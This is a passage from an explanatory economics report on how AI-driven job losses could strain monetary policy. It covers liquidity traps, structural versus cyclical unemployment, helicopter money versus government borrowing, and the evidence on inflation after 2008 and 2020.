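A central bank can't usefully cut its interest rate much below zero, because people can hold cash at zero interest instead. Economists call this limit the lower bound. An economy stuck there with too little spending is in a liquidity trap.

The 4.7 percent in the simulation is the return on machines and software, which are hard to sell quickly. Safe bonds pay less because people value being able to sell them quickly, so the policy rate is closer to zero. Fornaro and Wolf run a second simulation in which bonds pay five percentage points less than capital. The real policy rate starts at 0.5 percent, and full employment eventually requires a rate of about −0.4 percent. If the rate can't go below zero, output settles at about 102, compared with 110 without the limit, and employment stays about 6 percent below its full level.

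Without any cut, output would have fallen to 93. So a permanent cut of half a point raises output by almost a tenth in this model, which is a very strong response. If real firms and households react less, the central bank would need larger cuts and would reach the lower bound sooner.

Fornaro and Wolf also make the trap look closer than it is by assuming that the real interest rate can't fall below zero. The actual limit applies to the rate before subtracting inflation. If people expect 2 percent inflation, a policy rate of zero means a real rate of −2 percent, which is low enough for full employment in Fornaro and Wolf's example.

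With a natural rate of 1 percent and inflation at the 2 percent target, the Fed's policy rate would normally be about 3 percent, so it could cut by roughly three points. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the labor share would have to drop by about 13 points to lower the natural rate by that much. In the historical relationship that Cho and Williams found, a three-point fall in the natural rate goes with a seven- or eight-point drop in the labor share. Workers' share of US gross domestic income has fallen by 3.4 points since 2021.

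A lower labor share alone is therefore unlikely to exhaust the Fed's room to cut rates in the next few years. The greater danger is that it leaves the Fed less room to cut when an ordinary recession comes. The Fed cut its rate from 5.25 percent to near zero between September 2007 and December 2008 and still had to buy bonds.

### Cyclical or structural unemployment?

Suppose two paralegals lose their jobs, one because her firm's clients cut their spending and the other because her firm now drafts its contracts with AI. The first is cyclically unemployed, meaning she lost her job to weak demand, and lower interest rates can bring it back. The second may be structurally unemployed, meaning she would struggle to find work even in a strong economy because employers don't need her skills or want them only at much lower pay. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) notes that rate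 cuts can speed up workers' moves into new jobs but can't do much about structural unemployment.

Cook thinks unemployment could rise during an AI productivity boom even if the economy has no idle capacity for the Fed to put back to work. Rate cuts might then be unable to reduce unemployment "without also increasing inflationary pressure". Barr agrees that monetary policy can't fix structural unemployment, and he warns that officials may find it hard to tell structural from cyclical unemployment as it happens.

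The usefulness of rate cuts differs across his three scenarios for AI. With gradual adoption, some people are temporarily out of work because their skills don't match the new jobs, and rate cuts can help a little. In the jobless boom, where much of the unemployment is structural, cuts would mostly raise prices. In the third scenario, AI stops improving or fails to earn back what companies have spent on it. Investment then collapses, and heavily indebted firms may default. Rate cuts are the standard response to this kind of downturn, which would be mainly cyclical.

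Unemployment caused by AI isn't necessarily structural. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, AI causes all of the job losses, yet enough spending would restore full employment, because firms will hire everyone once real wages have fallen far enough. Unemployment is structural if the wage at which firms would hire everyone is lower than people can live on or will accept, or if AI can do all the work they can do at a lower cost. Structural unemployment becomes more likely as AI takes over more tasks.

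Inflation normally helps central banks tell whether unemployment is structural or caused by weak demand. When demand is weak, inflation tends to fall as unemployment rises, and a central bank can cut interest rates safely. Early automation makes this signal less reliable because it can raise prices while jobs are disappearing. Officials who saw unemployment and inflation rise together might conclude that the unemployment was structural, even if more spending would have reduced it. Lenzu recommends that central banks look more closely at firms' costs. Rising chip and electricity prices alongside falling labor costs would suggest a shortage of capital, while rising wages would suggest a shortage of workers.

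The Fed faced a similar problem in the late 1990s, when computers were raising productivity. Standard estimates implied that such low unemployment would push up inflation, and many economists wanted higher rates. The chair, Alan Greenspan, argued that the economy could now produce more than those estimates allowed, and he resisted sharp rate increases. He was right. Unemployment kept falling and inflation didn't rise sharply, although the boom in technology shares ended in a crash. Warsh has less freedom to act on the same argument, because inflation has been above target for five years and he worries that people will stop expecting it to return to normal.

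If the Fed cuts rates to fight structural unemployment, it gets more inflation and few extra jobs, and has to raise rates again later. If it keeps rates high during a shortage of demand, the economy loses future capacity as well as jobs. When inflation is low and people trust it to stay there, the risk of losing capacity is a good reason to cut rates if the cause of unemployment is unclear. With core inflation at 3.3 percent and rising, the argument for cutting is much weaker.

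Cook suggests that education, workforce programs and other policies outside the central bank may be better suited to helping workers displaced by AI, because they can reach those workers directly. A rate cut changes borrowing costs for the whole economy, including companies building data centers.

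## What is helicopter money, and how does it differ from government borrowing?

Helicopter money is a payment to households, or a tax cut, that the state finances with a permanent increase in central bank money. It reaches people who have lost their wages and have no savings, and the state can still use it when the interest rate is at zero. Economists dispute supporters' claims that it raises spending by more than the same payment financed by borrowing and that it leaves no debt behind.

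The name comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In 1969 he imagined a helicopter dropping $1,000 in banknotes on a community that considers the drop a "unique event which will never be repeated". In his main example, everyone picks up as much cash as they already held. They try to spend the excess, but whatever one person spends another receives, so the community can't get rid of the notes. Prices rise until they have doubled. People then want to hold twice as much cash as before, and nobody is richer. Friedman's example assumes there are no idle workers. In a slump, some of the extra spending would create jobs.

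In 1948, Friedman recommended something close to helicopter money, though Galí (2020) points out in *The effects of a money-financed fiscal stimulus* that he didn't recommend helicopter money itself. Under his proposal, the government would balance its budget at full employment, create money to cover its deficits in recessions, and withdraw money through surpluses in booms. He thought that borrowing in a recession did less harm than raising taxes, but that "it is still less deflationary to issue money".

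### One payment, three ways to finance it

Suppose the treasury sends a household $1,000. The treasury keeps its account at the central bank, which takes $1,000 off that account and adds $1,000 to the reserves of the household's bank. The bank then adds $1,000 to the household's deposit. These steps are the same however the treasury raises the money. Helicopter money differs from government borrowing in how the treasury refills its account.

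The treasury can sell a $1,000 bond to the public. A saver pays for it from her deposit, her bank loses $1,000 of reserves, and the treasury's account is full again. Households together have no more money in the bank than before, but one of them owns a new bond.

The central bank can then buy the bond from the saver with newly created reserves, so deposits and reserves both end up $1,000 higher. The treasury still pays interest on the bond, but the central bank returns its profits to the treasury. If the central bank later sells the bond, the buyer's payment removes the new deposits and reserves, and the public holds the debt again.

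The central bank can instead credit the treasury's account with $1,000 and never require repayment. This adds $1,000 to the central bank's liabilities without adding an asset. The central bank can keep operating because it pays its bills with money it creates, but it gets no bond income from the transfer to cover any interest on the new reserves.

| | The public buys the bond | The central bank buys the bond and may sell it later | The central bank creates the money for good |
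|---|---|---|---|
| Households | Own a $1,000 bond | Have $1,000 more in deposits | Have $1,000 more in deposits |
| Commercial banks | No change | Hold $1,000 more in reserves, owe depositors $1,000 more | Hold $1,000 more in reserves, owe depositors $1,000 more |
| Central bank | No change | Owns a $1,000 bond, owes banks $1,000 more | Owns nothing new, owes banks $1,000 more |
| Treasury | Owes the public $1,000 | Owes the central bank $1,000 | Owes nothing |

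Households and commercial banks can't tell a temporary bond purchase from permanent money creation on the day of the payment, because their accounts look the same either way. The difference depends on what the central bank does years later, so the effect of helicopter money depends heavily on what people expect. Quantitative easing, which normally belongs in the middle column, therefore becomes helicopter money if the central bank never reverses it and the treasury passes the savings on to taxpayers.

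### Does it always raise spending?

Buiter (2014), in *The Simple Analytics of Helicopter Money*, argues that a combined monetary and fiscal action of this kind can always raise private demand, "in principle without limit". His argument concerns base money, which is currency plus reserves, and it needs three conditions:

- People have a reason to hold base money other than the return on it, such as its convenience for payments. Otherwise they would exchange it all for bonds that pay interest.
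- Base money is irredeemable. The holder counts it as an asset, but the state never has to exchange it for anything else.
- Money has a positive price, so that people accept it in payment for goods.

An equation of the kind that Galí derives shows how permanent money can raise spending when borrowing doesn't. Leaving out government purchases, it is

consumption now = k × (money already held + present value of future income + present value of future money creation)

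Present value is what a future sum is worth today after allowing for interest, and k is the small fraction of lifetime wealth that households spend each period. Taxes and government debt don't appear in the formula. If the treasury borrows to send out $1,000, it must later raise taxes with a present value of $1,000, and households that foresee this save the whole payment. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence. Newly created money doesn't require later taxes, so it adds to households' wealth.

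Buiter shows that his result also holds when some of the future taxes fall on people not yet born, although borrowing then raises spending too. In his model, the fraction of wealth that people spend each year is roughly their rate of impatience plus their yearly chance of dying. If these are 2 and 2.5 percent, giving people $1,000 of new money that is never withdrawn raises spending by about $45 in the first year. The word "always" in Buiter's subtitle therefore means that helicopter money always raises spending, even if only slightly. To raise these households' spending by a large amount, the state would have to create a great deal of money.

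Buiter also takes prices, wages and interest rates as given, and he leaves open whether the extra spending raises output or prices. Carter and Mendes (2020), in *The Power of Helicopter Money Revisited*, find that the gain in wealth disappears once the analysis includes the interest people give up by holding the money. When bonds pay 4 percent, someone who keeps $1,000 in cash gives up $40 of interest a year. At that rate, the present value of losing $40 a year forever is $1,000. A single household can avoid this loss by spending the cash, but households as a group can't, because someone always has to hold it.

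If interest rates stay at zero forever, this objection fails because people give up no interest by holding money. But the state also saves no interest by issuing money instead of bonds. The only remaining difference is that the state never has to pay the money back, which is why Buiter needs the condition that money is irredeemable.

### Money against debt in Galí's model

Galí compares the two ways of financing a stimulus in a standard sticky-price model, where prices stay fixed for a year on average. The government cuts taxes by 1 percent of output in the first quarter, then halves the size of the cut each quarter. The cuts total half a percent of a year's output, or about $165 billion in today's US economy. He also examines an equally large increase in government purchases.

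Under debt financing, the central bank keeps inflation at zero whenever it can. Under money financing, it creates enough money to keep the government's real debt constant and lets the interest rate adjust.

To model the lower bound on interest rates, Galí assumes the natural rate of interest drops from 2 percent to −2 percent for six quarters. The government responds by cutting taxes or increasing purchases by 1 percent of output for as long as the drop lasts.

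| | Financed by debt | Financed by new money |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cut in normal times | No effect | Output rises by about 0.5 percent at first, and yearly inflation by about 0.4 points at its peak |
| Government purchases in normal times | Output rises slightly | Output rises by more than the purchases |
| Tax cut at the lower bound | No effect | Output and inflation fall by less than half as much as with no response |
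| Government purchases at the lower bound | Large effect on output and inflation | Slightly larger effect |

Tax cuts are closer to helicopter money than government purchases are, and in Galí's model they stimulate the economy only if they are financed with new money. But that result depends on assuming identical households that live forever and save all the money the government borrows to give them. If the treasury borrowed $1,000 and gave it to a worker in Fornaro and Wolf's model, who saves nothing, spending would immediately rise by $1,000. Richer people might owe higher taxes later, but they would hardly cut their spending now, because it depends little on their wealth. If AI caused a shortfall in spending, most of the stimulus would therefore come from giving money to people who will spend it, whether that money is borrowed or newly created.

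The comparison in normal times also changes both the financing and the interest-rate policy. In Galí's model, when the government borrows to buy more, the central bank raises interest rates to hold inflation at zero, and private spending falls. When the central bank creates the money instead, it lets real interest rates drop, and private spending rises. A central bank could allow the same drop in real rates while the government borrowed.

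Carter and Mendes test this idea with a six-quarter transfer in a deep slump. They vary how long the central bank creates money before it returns to its usual way of setting interest rates. Four quarters of money creation fund most of the transfer but have no more effect than debt, because the interest rate would have been zero during that year anyway. Longer commitments work better, but only because they keep interest rates low after the slump has passed. If the treasury borrowed the money and the central bank promised the same low rates (a policy called forward guidance), the effect on output and inflation would be the same.

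Forward guidance also carries less risk. In a financial panic, people often want to hold more money. A central bank that sets the interest rate supplies the extra money automatically. If it has instead tied money creation to the government's deficit, the panic pushes interest rates up and deepens the slump.

### Interest on reserves

Galí's and Buiter's results both require money that pays no interest. Banknotes pay none, but most of the money in a real helicopter drop would end up as bank reserves, and most large central banks now pay interest on those. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the rate it pays at 3.65 percent. It raised its target range in September, so the rate is probably now about 3.9 percent.

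Borio and Disyatat (2016), in *Helicopter money*, explain why the central bank can't simply stop paying interest on reserves. They had made the argument at greater length in a paper with Anna Zabai, where they called helicopter money "the illusion of a free lunch". Once the state has sent out the money, the banking system as a whole holds more reserves than it needs. If reserves earn no interest, each bank tries to lend its surplus to other banks overnight, but they have a surplus too, so the overnight interest rate falls to zero. Sending out banknotes instead would make no difference, because people would deposit the notes they didn't want and the banks would exchange them for reserves.

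Paying no interest on reserves does no harm in a slump. When the economy recovers and the central bank wants to raise rates, it has to pay interest on the reserves so that banks won't lend for less. At 4 percent, $1 trillion of new reserves costs $40 billion a year in interest, the same as if the treasury had borrowed the money by selling short-term debt at that rate. The central bank pays the interest on reserves out of profits that would otherwise go to the treasury, so taxpayers bear the cost either way.

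Reserves that pay the policy rate are in effect government debt whose interest rate can change from one day to the next. They cost the government less than a ten-year bond if rates later fall and more if rates rise. Carter and Mendes also model this case and find that creating interest-paying reserves stimulates the economy no more than borrowing does. Borio and Disyatat conclude that helicopter money "is just fiscal policy dressed up".

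### Can the state avoid the interest?

The central bank could pay no interest on the new reserves and accept an overnight rate of zero. The state then avoids interest costs, but the central bank can no longer raise rates to control inflation. Borio and Disyatat expect this to end in fiscal dominance, where the central bank sets policy to meet the government's need for finance rather than the inflation target.

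In Project Syndicate's *Demystifying Monetary Finance*, Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, proposes higher reserve requirements. Commercial banks would have to hold the reserves created by helicopter money at zero interest, and central banks would pay the policy rate only on reserves above the required amount. No bank would then lend its extra reserves for less than the policy rate, so the central bank would keep control of interest rates.

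But the commercial banks now hold $1 trillion that earns nothing, while they pay depositors something close to the market rate. At 4 percent they lose about $40 billion a year, so the requirement works as a tax on banking that replaces the state's interest bill. Banks would recover the loss by charging borrowers more or paying depositors less. US bank deposits are roughly $18 trillion, so the loss equals about 0.2 percentage points of interest on every deposit. Some customers would move to money-market funds and other lenders that the requirement doesn't cover.

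Turner accepts that the cost in every case is the amount of the payment times the interest rate. In *Why a future tax on bank credit intermediation does not offset the stimulative effect...*, he argues that helicopter money still raises spending more reliably than debt does, because of when the cost arrives. In his example, someone given $10,000 might save it all if they know they must repay it whatever happens, but is better off spending some of it now if they must repay it only once prices have risen.

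Turner says a helicopter drop when interest rates are at their lower bound resembles the second gift. If people save the money, demand stays weak, interest rates stay at zero and the tax on banks never arises. If they spend it, interest rates eventually rise and the tax begins, but by then the policy has raised demand as intended.

Turner's argument is sound but limited, because short-term government debt has much the same property. It also costs nothing while interest rates are zero, and its cost rises only when they do. Unlike with helicopter money, the state must eventually repay the debt or replace it with new debt, but this matters only to people who expect higher taxes as a result. Turner's argument also assumes interest rates near zero. With the Fed paying close to 4 percent interest, a helicopter drop today would immediately cost the state or the banks money.

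### Permanence and credibility

Permanent helicopter money is cheaper than debt only if it pays no interest and the public eventually wants to hold all of it at normal interest rates. If the central bank promises never to withdraw the new reserves but pays interest on them, it has created a debt that the state never repays and pays interest on for ever.

Prices could have to rise a lot before people willingly hold an extra $1 trillion in cash. US currency in circulation was roughly $2.4 trillion in 2025, so another $1 trillion would increase it by about two-fifths. If people want to hold the same amount of cash relative to their incomes, they will willingly hold the extra once total dollar income has also risen by two-fifths. That takes about nine years if income grows at 4 percent a year. If income has to rise faster than that, most of the increase must come from higher prices.

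*Money-Financed Fiscal Programs* (English, Erceg and Lopez-Salido, 2017) models a program of this kind, in which the government buys goods and services with new currency that the central bank promises never to withdraw. In the model, if everyone believes the promise, each dollar of government spending raises output by about five dollars, even when interest rates are above their lower bound. This happens because people expect much higher prices and the central bank lets real interest rates fall sharply until prices have caught up, which causes a boom. The public then holds enough extra currency to cover the cost of the program.

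A central bank with a 2 percent inflation target would struggle to convince people that it will allow this, because the public knows officials will want to bring inflation down once the economy has recovered. English and colleagues therefore also simulate a public that learns only gradually whether the new money is permanent. In that simulation, the program does little or nothing to raise output in the near term. If firms react to the higher inflation by changing their prices more often, the program may do little for output later either, and most of its effect is on inflation.

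English and colleagues find historical cases in which money-financed spending raised output and prices, including the US Civil War and Japan in the 1930s. In those cases, people could see there was an emergency, which made the change of policy easier to believe. Britain combined loose monetary and fiscal policy in the 1960s without such an emergency. Economic activity rose, but so did inflation, and bringing it back down hurt the economy. English and colleagues prefer a more modest promise that the central bank will keep interest rates lower than usual while the treasury spends in a deep recession.

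Payments that replace wages lost to AI would differ from all of these programs because they might have no end date. Friedman's community knew that the helicopter would never return. If households received a money-financed payment every month, they and the firms that set prices would expect the payments to continue. Galí warns that repeated use of money financing would raise inflation and lead people to link wages and prices to inflation, which would weaken the effect on output. Turner thinks the most serious argument against money financing is that politicians would be tempted to use it repeatedly. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, has proposed letting the central bank decide the amount.

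### How much money will people hold without interest?

There is one kind of central bank money that really is almost free to the state. As an economy grows, people want more banknotes for payments and savings, and the state can supply them at little cost without causing inflation above its target. Economists call the gain seigniorage. For small rates of money growth, it is approximately

seigniorage as a share of GDP = growth rate of currency × (currency ÷ GDP)

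US currency is about 7 percent of GDP, taking $2.4 trillion of notes and coins and a GDP of $33 trillion. Galí's figures imply a similar ratio for all base money, including reserves, on average between 1960 and 2015. If inflation is 2 percent and the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the public's demand for currency grows by about 4 percent. That gives

4% × $2.4 trillion = $96 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of GDP

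Paying each of roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or almost 10 percent of GDP, before any savings on other programs. Seigniorage at stable inflation would cover 3 percent of the cost, or about $30 a month for each adult.

Most of this $96 billion isn't new revenue either. When the public wants more notes, the Fed normally buys government bonds in exchange and passes the interest, minus its costs, to the treasury. If the state gave the new currency to households, the Fed wouldn't own those bonds and the treasury would lose the interest.

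The dollar figure may not apply to other countries. People in the euro area hold more base money relative to income, according to Galí, so the yield there could be somewhat higher. Foreigners hold a large part of US currency, an advantage few other countries have. The yield would fall in any country if people stopped using cash.

A government can raise more by creating money faster, but only through inflation. To collect 1 percent of GDP, about a tenth of the cost of the transfer, the United States would need to increase the amount of currency by roughly 15 percent a year. With 2 percent economic growth, that would imply inflation of about 13 percent a year. Actual inflation would be higher, because people hold less cash when it loses value quickly.

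Faster economic growth would allow new money to cover more of the transfer. Elon Musk claims that AI will expand output enough to prevent large money-financed payments from causing inflation. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year with inflation at 2 percent, currency could grow by about 12 percent. That would yield about $290 billion in the first year, still only 9 percent of the cost of the transfer.

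The rest of the money would end up as reserves. At an interest rate of 4 percent, each year's payments would add about $125 billion to the annual cost of reserves, borne either by taxpayers as interest or by banks as a tax. After ten years, the cost would be about $1.25 trillion a year, not counting interest on the interest. Short-term borrowing would cost about the same. If AI eventually pushed the natural rate so low that the Fed kept its rate at zero for years, the payments would add almost nothing to the state's interest costs during that time, but the costs would return if rates rose again.

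## What did money creation do to prices after 2008 and after 2020?

The Federal Reserve has created trillions of dollars of reserves twice since 2008, with very different results. After the financial crisis, it bought bonds for most of six years, and inflation stayed mostly below its 2 percent target for a decade. When it bought bonds again in 2020 and 2021, the Treasury was also sending money to most households, and inflation reached a 40-year high of 7.25 percent in June 2022. Neither episode was helicopter money in the strict sense, because the Fed could let the bonds mature without replacing them, as it did with more than $2 trillion of them after 2022.

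The table compares the two episodes using rounded US figures. Broad money (M2) is currency plus bank deposits and similar accounts that households and firms can easily spend.

| | December 2007 to December 2019 | February 2020 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's assets | From $0.9 trillion to $4.2 trillion | From $4.2 trillion to $8.9 trillion |
| Broad money | Up 105% (6% a year) | Up 40% (18% a year) |
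| GDP in dollars | Up about 50% (3% a year) | Up about 16% (8% a year) |
| Consumer prices | Up 22% (1.7% a year) | Up 10% (5% a year) |

The Fed's assets grew almost fivefold after 2008 but only doubled after 2020, so their growth can't explain why inflation was higher the second time. Broad money (M2) explains it better, since it grew three times as fast after 2020 as after 2008. But prices didn't follow M2 closely either. M2 doubled between 2007 and 2019 while dollar GDP rose by half, so people spent the average dollar about a quarter less often.

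### Why bond purchases raised prices so little

A bond purchase swaps one asset for another. A pension fund that sells a bond to the Fed is no richer, apart from any rise in bond prices that the purchases cause, and it will probably buy another bond or some shares. If the seller is a commercial bank, deposits don't rise, because the bank holds reserves in place of the bond. The purchases lowered long-term interest rates, which encouraged some borrowing and spending, but they gave no money to people who had lost their jobs.

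Bank reserves rose from less than $50 billion before the crisis to about $2.8 trillion in 2014, yet inflation stayed low. Mortgage losses, stricter capital rules and a shortage of creditworthy borrowers probably held back lending more than the interest the Fed began paying on reserves in October 2008, which is a popular explanation for the low inflation. The Fed paid only 0.25 percent for most of the period, far less than a sound loan earns. Banks could have made more loans and so created more deposits, but this wouldn't have reduced their total reserves, because reserves that leave one bank arrive at another.

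Interest on reserves mattered more once the economy had recovered. By December 2018 the Fed had raised its target rate to between 2.25 and 2.5 percent, while banks still held more than $1.5 trillion of reserves. Because the Fed paid interest on those reserves, it could restrain spending without first withdrawing them.

Fiscal policy did little to make up for weak private demand. The 2009 stimulus act cost slightly more than 5 percent of that year's GDP (Bernanke and Blanchard 2023, *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*). Budgets then tightened, and the federal deficit fell from almost 10 percent of GDP in 2009 to 2.4 percent in 2015. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent and stayed above 6 percent until well into 2014.

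Weak demand may not be the whole explanation. Inflation was below 2 percent in 101 of the 129 months from June 2009 to February 2020, and in *Demand versus Supply* (2026), the San Francisco Fed economist Lansing attributes this mainly to supply. Lansing estimated how inflation responds to demand, supply and expectations, then simulated inflation from December 2007 with only demand or only supply allowed to vary. The supply-only simulation came closer to actual inflation in every version. If that is right, bond purchases did little to raise inflation partly because they act on demand, while inflation was low mainly because of supply.

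However, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2026), in *Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?*, estimate that between 2008 and 2012 supply problems pushed US prices up, while weak demand and unexpectedly tight monetary policy pushed them down. The cause of low inflation may have changed as the economy recovered. Inflation might have been even lower without the purchases, so low inflation after 2008 doesn't show that they had no effect.

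The Bank of Japan began quantitative easing earlier, in 2001, and raised banks' reserves from about ¥5 trillion to more than ¥30 trillion, while consumer prices fell slightly. The bank withdrew most of the increase within months of ending the program in 2006, so anyone who had doubted that the new money would stay was right.

In 2013 the Bank of Japan tried again on a much larger scale and promised 2 percent inflation in about two years. Central bank money nearly quadrupled between the end of 2012 and the end of 2019. Consumer prices rose by about 6 percent over those seven years, and roughly two percentage points of that came from a higher sales tax. Inflation settled above 2 percent only in 2022, when energy prices jumped and the yen fell. Inflation is more likely to have stayed low because firms and workers had stopped expecting prices to rise than because of tight budgets, since the government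 ran large deficits for most of this time.

### What was different in 2020 and 2021

Congress passed three relief laws between March 2020 and March 2021, with headline costs of $2.2 trillion, $0.9 trillion and $1.9 trillion. Bernanke and Blanchard put the first two at a combined 15 percent or so of 2020 GDP and the third at about 8 percent of 2021 GDP. Relative to the economy, the three together were about four and a half times the size of the 2009 act.

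Each law included a payment to most households: $1,200 per adult, then $600, then $1,400, with more for children. The three rounds cost $292 billion, $142 billion and $409 billion (Parker, Schild and colleagues, 2022, *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending During the Pandemic*). The total was $843 billion, about a sixth of the packages. Much of the rest went to unemployment benefits, states and cities, and firms through loans that the government later forgave.

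According to Arias and colleagues, annual government purchases of goods and services rose by 2.0 percent of GDP from 2007 to 2009 and again from 2019 to 2021. Transfers to people rose by 2.8 percent of GDP in the first period and 6.9 percent in the second. Subsidies, mostly to firms, barely changed in the first period and rose by 2.6 percent of GDP in the second. So nearly all of the pandemic increase beyond that of 2007 to 2009 went directly to households and firms, on top of whatever they were earning.

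The Fed meanwhile bought about $3.3 trillion of treasury bonds, two-thirds of the headline cost of the three laws, and $1.3 trillion of mortgage bonds. The treasury borrowed to make the payments, and the Fed then bought many of the new bonds from investors. Households kept the deposits, so broad money grew much faster than after 2008. The economist Scott Sumner, who gives the 40 percent figure for M2 in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, calls this by far the fastest two-year growth in modern times. He was surprised that a recent statistical study by William Kinlaw and colleagues found that fiscal stimulus played a major role in the inflation and the money supply played little. Stimulus and the money supply rose together because the payments arrived as new deposits, so it is hard to separate their effects using the pandemic data.

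Inflation stayed below 2 percent for the first year and then rose quickly, which few officials expected. Bernanke and Blanchard note that the Fed's inflation forecasts changed little between September 2020 and June 2021, although Congress had passed $2.8 trillion of new support in between.

### How much of the payments did households spend?

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), in *How Did U.S. Consumers Use Their Stimulus Payments?*, surveyed a large sample of Americans about the first payment. Only 15 percent said they had mostly spent it or planned to, according to their VoxEU article, *How US consumers use their stimulus payments*. Another 33 percent had mostly saved it, and 52 percent had mostly used it to repay debt. On average, people reported spending about 40 percent of the payment. Those who were short of cash, were outside the labor force or received smaller amounts spent a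 larger share. The payments had no meaningful effect on how much people wanted to work, except that a fifth of the unemployed said the money made them search harder for a job.

People don't always know what they would have done without a payment, so Parker and colleagues used a government survey of household purchases to compare similar households that received different amounts or nothing. Households spent between 5 and 16 percent of the first payment on services and nondurable goods, such as food, in the three months when it arrived. Including durable goods, such as cars and furniture, raises the average to about 24 percent. After another three months, households had spent roughly 45 percent of the first payment and 60 percent of the second, though these estimates are imprecise. Parker and colleagues detected almost no spending from the third payment, but many households did not report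 receiving it.

Bank records give higher figures. Three studies that Parker and colleagues review found that people spent between 25 and 66 percent of the first payment within a few weeks. The households in such data are often poorer than average, with an average income of about $21,000 in one of the studies. Researchers using bank records can also mistake a debt repayment for a purchase. The team's earlier paper, *Household Spending Responses to the Economic Impact Payments of 2020*, offers some support for the survey answers. People who said they had mostly spent the money increased their spending on nondurables and services by 14 percent of the payment, while those who said they had mostly saved it showed no increase.

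How much of the first payment households spent depended most on their savings. Households with less than $2,000 in easily available money spent it at about two and a half times the rate of households in the middle third, and those with more than $12,500 spent hardly any of it. The payments also reached far more people than had lost income. By mid-2020 the government had sent about 145 million payments, while employment had fallen by 22 million.

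If households spent 45 percent of the first payment and 60 percent of the second within about six months, that spending came to a little over $200 billion, or about 1 percent of a year's GDP. So immediate spending from the checks can't alone explain the inflation of 2021 and 2022. The rest of the money left households with less debt and more in the bank, and they could spend it later, once shops and restaurants had reopened. None of the household studies could measure how much of it they spent then.

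### Estimates from comparing countries

The pandemic disrupted supply everywhere, but governments spent different amounts in response. If inflation was higher where governments spent more, spending is a plausible cause of the difference. Jordà and co-authors at the San Francisco Fed compared countries in early 2022. The United States had a larger stimulus than other countries and higher inflation afterwards, according to Lansing's summary of their work. Jordà and co-authors estimated that the extra support had raised US inflation by about three percentage points by the end of 2021.

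Europe's later experience weakens that comparison. *The Drivers of Post-Pandemic Inflation* (Giannone and Primiceri, 2024) finds that inflation in the euro area followed almost the same path as in the United States about six months later, so much of the gap in early 2022 was a difference in timing. The war in Ukraine raised European gas and electricity prices, but euro-area inflation had already passed 5 percent before the invasion. Japan is another reason for caution, because it paid every resident ¥100,000 in 2020, about 2.4 percent of GDP in total, and its consumer prices were roughly flat in 2021.

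Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023*, use 37 countries and a more exact theory. Unexpected inflation lowers the real value of what a government already owes, so it can pay for new spending in place of taxes. It does so only until the old debt matures and investors can demand a higher interest rate. A government with a lot of long-term debt therefore needs less inflation to pay for the same spending. In simplified form:

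extra inflation per year = s × extra spending ÷ (debt × average years to maturity)

Spending and debt are shares of GDP, and s is the share of the extra spending that inflation pays for. Barro and Bianchi estimate s at about 80 percent, with higher taxes or lower spending in the future covering the other 20 percent. In their sample, government spending averaged 36.0 percent of GDP in 2019, 41.4 percent in 2020 and 39.1 percent in 2021. Spending above the 2019 level therefore totaled 8.5 percent of a year's GDP over the two years. For a country whose debt equals its GDP and matures in five years on average, the formula gives 0.8 × 8.5 ÷ 5, or about 1.4 percentage points of extra inflation a year for five years.

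This is good evidence that fiscal policy affected which countries had more inflation. The method removes anything that hit all countries at once, so it can't show how much of the worldwide increase in inflation came from government spending. It also assumes that governments didn't spend more for reasons that would have raised inflation anyway. Barro and Bianchi report that spending was almost unrelated to how deep a country's recession was, which makes this assumption more believable.

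### Estimates from wages, prices and output

Bernanke, the former Fed chair, and Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, followed inflation through the US labor market. Their model has two main equations, which in words are

wage growth = expected inflation + catch-up for past surprises + effect of a tight labor market

price growth = wage growth + changes in other costs and in profit margins

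Two more equations describe how people revise their expectations after prices rise. Bernanke and Blanchard estimated the model on pre-pandemic data, then fed in the actual changes in energy prices, food prices, shortages and job vacancies. Most of the inflation surge came through the second equation, as prices rose faster than wages could explain. Tight labor markets contributed little at first, but their effect lasts longer. Bernanke and Blanchard (2024) report that staff at ten other central banks applied the model to their own economies and also found that food and energy played a large role.

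Lorenzoni (2025) reworked the model, which originally took the shortages as given, so that fiscal policy could cause some of them. In the reworked model, fiscal policy accounts for a total of 2.4 percentage points of US inflation between early 2020 and early 2025, while supply chains contribute little on their own. Lorenzoni also finds that most of the price responses in the original model are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

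Giannone and Primiceri reached the opposite conclusion from less data, using only output and consumer prices. They attributed surprises to demand when both were higher than past patterns predicted, and to supply when the two moved in opposite directions. After estimating the normal patterns from 1997 to 2019, they found that demand explains more than half of the rise and fall in US inflation, and an even larger share in the euro area. Adding energy prices didn't change the result, because strong demand caused most of the increase in energy prices.

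They explain the result by how central banks normally behave. If a central bank always defends a 2 percent target, a supply disruption lowers output but can't raise inflation much, because the bank raises interest rates. For inflation to reach 7 percent, spending must have been higher than the bank would usually have allowed. Demand in this result therefore includes the effects of the Fed's decision to keep its rate near zero until March 2022, the relief laws, and people's eagerness to go out again, which can't be separated in their basic model.

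Arias and colleagues separate out fiscal transfers, using data going back to 1953 and a model in which the economy's responses can change over time. They estimate that transfers had raised the US price level by about 5 percent by the end of 2021, and that most of the later increase came from supply disruptions. They also find that without the transfers, output per person would have fallen by more than 20 percent, as in the Great Depression. Demand as a whole lowers prices in their model, but raises them when they hold the responses constant, as Giannone and Primiceri do. Transfers raise prices in both versions.

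The estimates for output look too large. In this model, transfers worth an extra 0.1 percent of GDP raise output by almost 0.4 percent a year later, yet households spent less than half of the first payment within six months. The estimates also rely on extrapolation, because the pandemic transfers were up to 50 times the size of a typical unexpected change in transfers in the earlier data.

di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus under Supply Constraints*, took another route and built a model of many industries that buy from one another. In it, demand explains about two-thirds of US inflation from December 2019 to June 2022, and fiscal stimulus accounts for at least half of that demand. Fiscal policy is then responsible for at least a third of the inflation the model produces.

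### Why the estimates disagree

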